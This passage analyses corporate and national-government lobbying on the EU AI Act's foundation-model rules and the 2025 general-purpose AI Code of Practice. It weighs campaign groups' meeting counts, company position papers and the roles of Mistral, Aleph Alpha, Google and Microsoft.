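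A later count covering the whole year appears in LobbyControl's report on EU lobbying, *Brüssel im Fadenkreuz von Machtinteressen* (Katzemich, Eschmann and Eberhardt, 2024). The count uses data that Corporate Europe Observatory collected.

| Meetings on AI with senior Commission officials, 2023 | November 2023 count | Later count | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 84 | 93 | 9 |
| Civil society | 12 | 21 | 9 |
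| Others | 1 | 6 | 5 |
| Total | 97 | 120 | 23 |

The industry share fell from about 87% to 78%. If the group categorised meetings in the same way both times, companies and civil society had equal numbers of the meetings added after November. This does not prove that access became more equal as the talks ended, because some of these may have been earlier meetings that the Commission published late. The first count overstated the imbalance for the year as a whole, but industry still had more than four times as many meetings as civil society.

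In a joint press release of 12 March 2024, Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) misstated the 78% figure, which is a share of meetings, as "78% of senior Commission officials meeting with industry on AI".

"Industry" also covers companies that wanted different things. Uber, Snap and Spotify told the Commission they were worried about the rules for high-risk systems, which were disputed separately. Therefore, not all of the 84 meetings can be counted as lobbying against duties for foundation models.

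### The argument from access to weaker rules

Members of the European Parliament reported 67 meetings on AI in March 2023, the busiest month, just as Benifei and Tudorache proposed the high-risk label that Parliament later dropped. Meetings with the Commission peaked in June and July, after Parliament settled its position in June. The group relied largely on this timing, along with internal documents, to conclude that "Big Tech largely succeeded in preventing much-needed requirements".

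The timing of the meetings is weak evidence of their influence. Companies lobby hardest when a proposal threatens them, so a burst of meetings would follow a strict proposal whether or not the meetings achieved anything. Parliament's change of course in the spring also gave companies only part of what they wanted, since it came with Article 28b, which Google later opposed.

The conclusion was also premature. The group acknowledged in the same study that the rules for foundation models remained "under heated political discussion", and it thought negotiators might scrap them. Negotiators kept the rules, but the adopted duties are lighter than those Parliament had proposed.

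The company papers are better evidence than the meeting counts. Meta sent governments a 134-page table that copied the negotiators' own four-column document, with "Meta's suggestion" in place of the draft agreement. Few civil society groups had the resources to produce anything like it. Microsoft sent governments an updated position on 13 October, asking that the Act cover "only the most capable category of models". The press first reported the new plan for tiers on 17 October, and the group took the timing as proof that Microsoft had inside knowledge of the trilogues.

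Microsoft may well have had such knowledge, but the wording alone does not prove it. Google had asked for the same limit in early September, before negotiators took up the new plan. The papers, which went to national governments, mainly show that companies had the means to lobby in great detail.

### France, Germany and Italy

Another explanation is that the pressure to weaken the rules came mainly from three national governments, including France's, that wanted to protect their own AI companies. In May 2022, as chair of the Council, France proposed regulating foundation models however people used them, according to TIME's *E.U.’s AI Regulation Could Be Softened After Pushback From Biggest Members*. But by the autumn of 2023, the French finance minister, Bruno Le Maire, was saying that "before regulating, we must innovate", and named Mistral AI, a Paris start-up founded that spring, as a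 promising company.

Italy, France and Germany set out their position in *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023), which reached the other negotiators the weekend after *Byte by byte* came out. They proposed that developers publish information about their models and follow a code of conduct, which Agence Europe reported would carry no penalties at first. They also rejected the Commission's two-tier plan, which would have placed light duties on most foundation models and stricter ones on the most capable.

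The Commission gave ground almost immediately. On 19 November it presented a softer version, in which the most powerful models would face only an additional, non-binding code of conduct. Senior officials and members of Parliament discussed the proposal two days later. TIME, which had seen it, attributed the change to resistance from some governments. This is the clearest known case of the Commission retreating on foundation models that autumn. It followed pressure from national governments and came more than six weeks after Google's last traced meeting with Breton's cabinet.

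Start-ups had helped to shape the governments' position. Cédric O, a former French digital minister, was an adviser to Mistral and one of its owners. In June 2023, he helped organise an open letter from more than 150 executives against Parliament's draft. In Germany, the start-up Aleph Alpha had 12 meetings with ministers and state secretaries, including Chancellor Olaf Scholz, between June and November. LobbyControl obtained documents in which the company argued that the law should regulate only applications, a position the German government later took.

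Mistral's representatives also met Viola of DG CNECT to discuss generative AI. The meeting took place just over two months after the company was founded in April 2023, around the same time as Google's.

These companies wanted much the same rules as Google, but partly to avoid giving large US companies an advantage. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, told TIME that regulating applications was the only way to prevent "US regulatory capture". Robert Habeck, Germany's economy minister, feared that very large companies could cope with strict rules while firms like Aleph Alpha could not. On this view, duties for model developers would have helped Google by burdening its smaller rivals.

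### The groups' answer

In December 2023, as the final trilogue began, Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech lobbying should not derail the AI Act* called the three governments' opposition "the result of Big Tech’s intense lobbying". It said European companies had merely joined in.

By March 2024, Corporate Europe Observatory had changed its emphasis. In an article published before Parliament's final vote, it wrote that the large American companies had begun the campaign, but that lobbying by Mistral and Aleph Alpha "tipped the scales" (Corporate Europe Observatory, 2024). It cited the journalist Luca Bertuzzi, who reported that people involved in the talks had noticed Google, Microsoft and others lobbying less towards the end, because Mistral was doing their "dirty work".

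The group could point to the partnership with Mistral and €15 million investment that Microsoft announced in February 2024. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, later said the talks had taken "some months of work", a period that overlapped with Mistral's lobbying on the Act, as Bertuzzi (2024) reported in *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act*. Green members of the European Parliament asked Breton and Vestager to examine whether Mistral had acted as a front for Microsoft.

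Google's ties to Mistral were looser. Mensch had worked for Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, had invested in Mistral. Google also had a representative on the French government's generative AI advisory committee, alongside Mensch and O. These ties do not show that Google directed Mistral's lobbying or needed to, since Mistral had its own reasons to oppose the rules.

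The March version fits the evidence better than the December one, but it weakens the case against Breton's office. If the decisive pressure came from start-ups through Paris and Berlin, Google's meetings in Brussels mattered less. Jascha Bareis's Verfassungsblog article *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023) similarly attributed the three governments' position to pressure from Aleph Alpha and Mistral. The article relied on Corporate Europe Observatory's earlier research for the wider picture of lobbying, so it is only partly independent support.

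The three governments did not get everything they wanted either. On 11 December, three days after the deal, President Emmanuel Macron said the planned rules were "not a good idea", according to Brussels Signal's *EU’s AI regulation framework ‘not a good idea’, Macron says* (2023). The start-ups were happier. Mensch called the final Act "perfectly manageable", and Aleph Alpha's founder, Jonas Andrulis, credited "significant improvements on the finish line".

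### Breton's position in the final weeks

Breton publicly opposed leaving foundation models to self-regulation. HyScaler's *Empower Ambitions* (2023) reports that he told an audience in Marseille in late November that Mistral was lobbying for its own business rather than the public interest. This is a technology company's blog post, so it is a weak source for his words. On 1 December, the research centre Stanford CRFM (2023) still listed the Commission and Spain as supporting a two-tier approach rather than the three governments' plan for self-regulation.

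When negotiators reached a deal, Breton described it in *Statement by Commissioner Breton* (2023) as "binding but balanced". He wrote that "a number of companies, backed by non-EU countries, tried to discourage us", and that one of their arguments was that developers should regulate themselves. He agreed with the campaigners that companies had lobbied hard, but maintained that they had failed. He also wrote that negotiators had adjusted the rules for large models "to avoid excessive burden", which had been one of the industry's main concerns.

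Breton had an obvious interest in presenting the Act as a victory over lobbyists, and his public statements do not show what his cabinet told Google in private. The Commission's proposal of 19 November was also much closer to self-regulation than the position he took in his speeches. Still, the final Act was stricter than that proposal, so if Google had persuaded the Commission to settle for a voluntary code, that success did not last until the end of the trilogue.

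Neither Google nor the Commission appears to have replied publicly to *Byte by byte*.

### LobbyControl's work on the Google meetings

LobbyControl and Corporate Europe Observatory worked together on a petition against secrecy in trilogues and on the March 2024 research, for which LobbyControl investigated Aleph Alpha. Its 2024 lobbying report used the Commission figures to illustrate how companies gain influence through private meetings. But Katzemich and colleagues cautioned that such methods do not guarantee that digital companies get what they want. They credited public pressure with making another EU law, the Digital Markets Act, ambitious.

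LobbyControl asked for documents on Google's 2023 meetings only in late 2024, after the AI Act had become law. Besides the request about Viola, it asked about several meetings with other Commissioners, including Jourová's with Google on 29 May 2023, five days after Pichai met Breton (Duffy 2024, *Věra Jourová meeting with Google 2023-05-29*). LobbyControl does not appear to have published any analysis of Google's meetings with Breton, his cabinet or Viola. Its conclusions about the AI Act came before these requests and were based on other evidence.

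### The 2025 report on the Code of Practice

On 30 April 2025, the two groups published a study of the code of practice for general-purpose AI models, as Kroet (2025) reported in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*. The AI Office, part of DG CNECT, was overseeing the drafting. At a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025, Google complained that other participants "heavily outweighed" model developers, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*.

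Google had a point about the numbers, since nearly 400 organisations took part and most did not build models. But developers had their own workshops with the chairs who led the drafting. Civil society groups got a workshop only after the third draft, when organisers told them that only minor changes were still possible. In the larger meetings, participants had to submit questions in advance and could not unmute themselves.

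The study also linked a change in the third draft of the code to a request from Google and Microsoft. In identical wording, both companies had asked the drafters to move "large-scale, illegal discrimination" from the risks that developers must assess to an optional list. The drafters may have had other reasons for the change, but this is much closer to evidence of influence than a count of meetings. Agence Europe's *Google and xAI announce they will adhere to AI Code of Practice* reported that Google still criticised the code's effect on European competitiveness when it agreed to sign the final version.

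The groups also objected to the consultants the Commission had hired to support the drafting. One, Wavestone, had helped Microsoft introduce its AI assistant in French companies. Google was a paying member of another, the think tank CEPS. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom the groups consulted, said such ties did not "necessarily and automatically" amount to a conflict of interest, but could be a political problem.

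The Commission did not answer the groups' request for comment before publication. In June, the groups complained to the European Ombudsman (Kroet, *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*, 2025) that the Commission had failed to respond to their concerns (Table.Media, *GPAI Code of Conduct*, 2025).

Google has not answered the groups' more recent criticism either. In 2026 the Business and Human Rights Centre, which asks companies to respond to allegations about their conduct, invited Google to comment on the groups' joint analysis of lobbying on the Digital Omnibus and on Corporate Europe Observatory's study of lobbying on the Digital Fairness Act, a planned consumer law. Apple, Snap and TikTok rejected the claims about the consumer law, while Google and Meta did not respond. Neither report dealt with the 2023 meetings.
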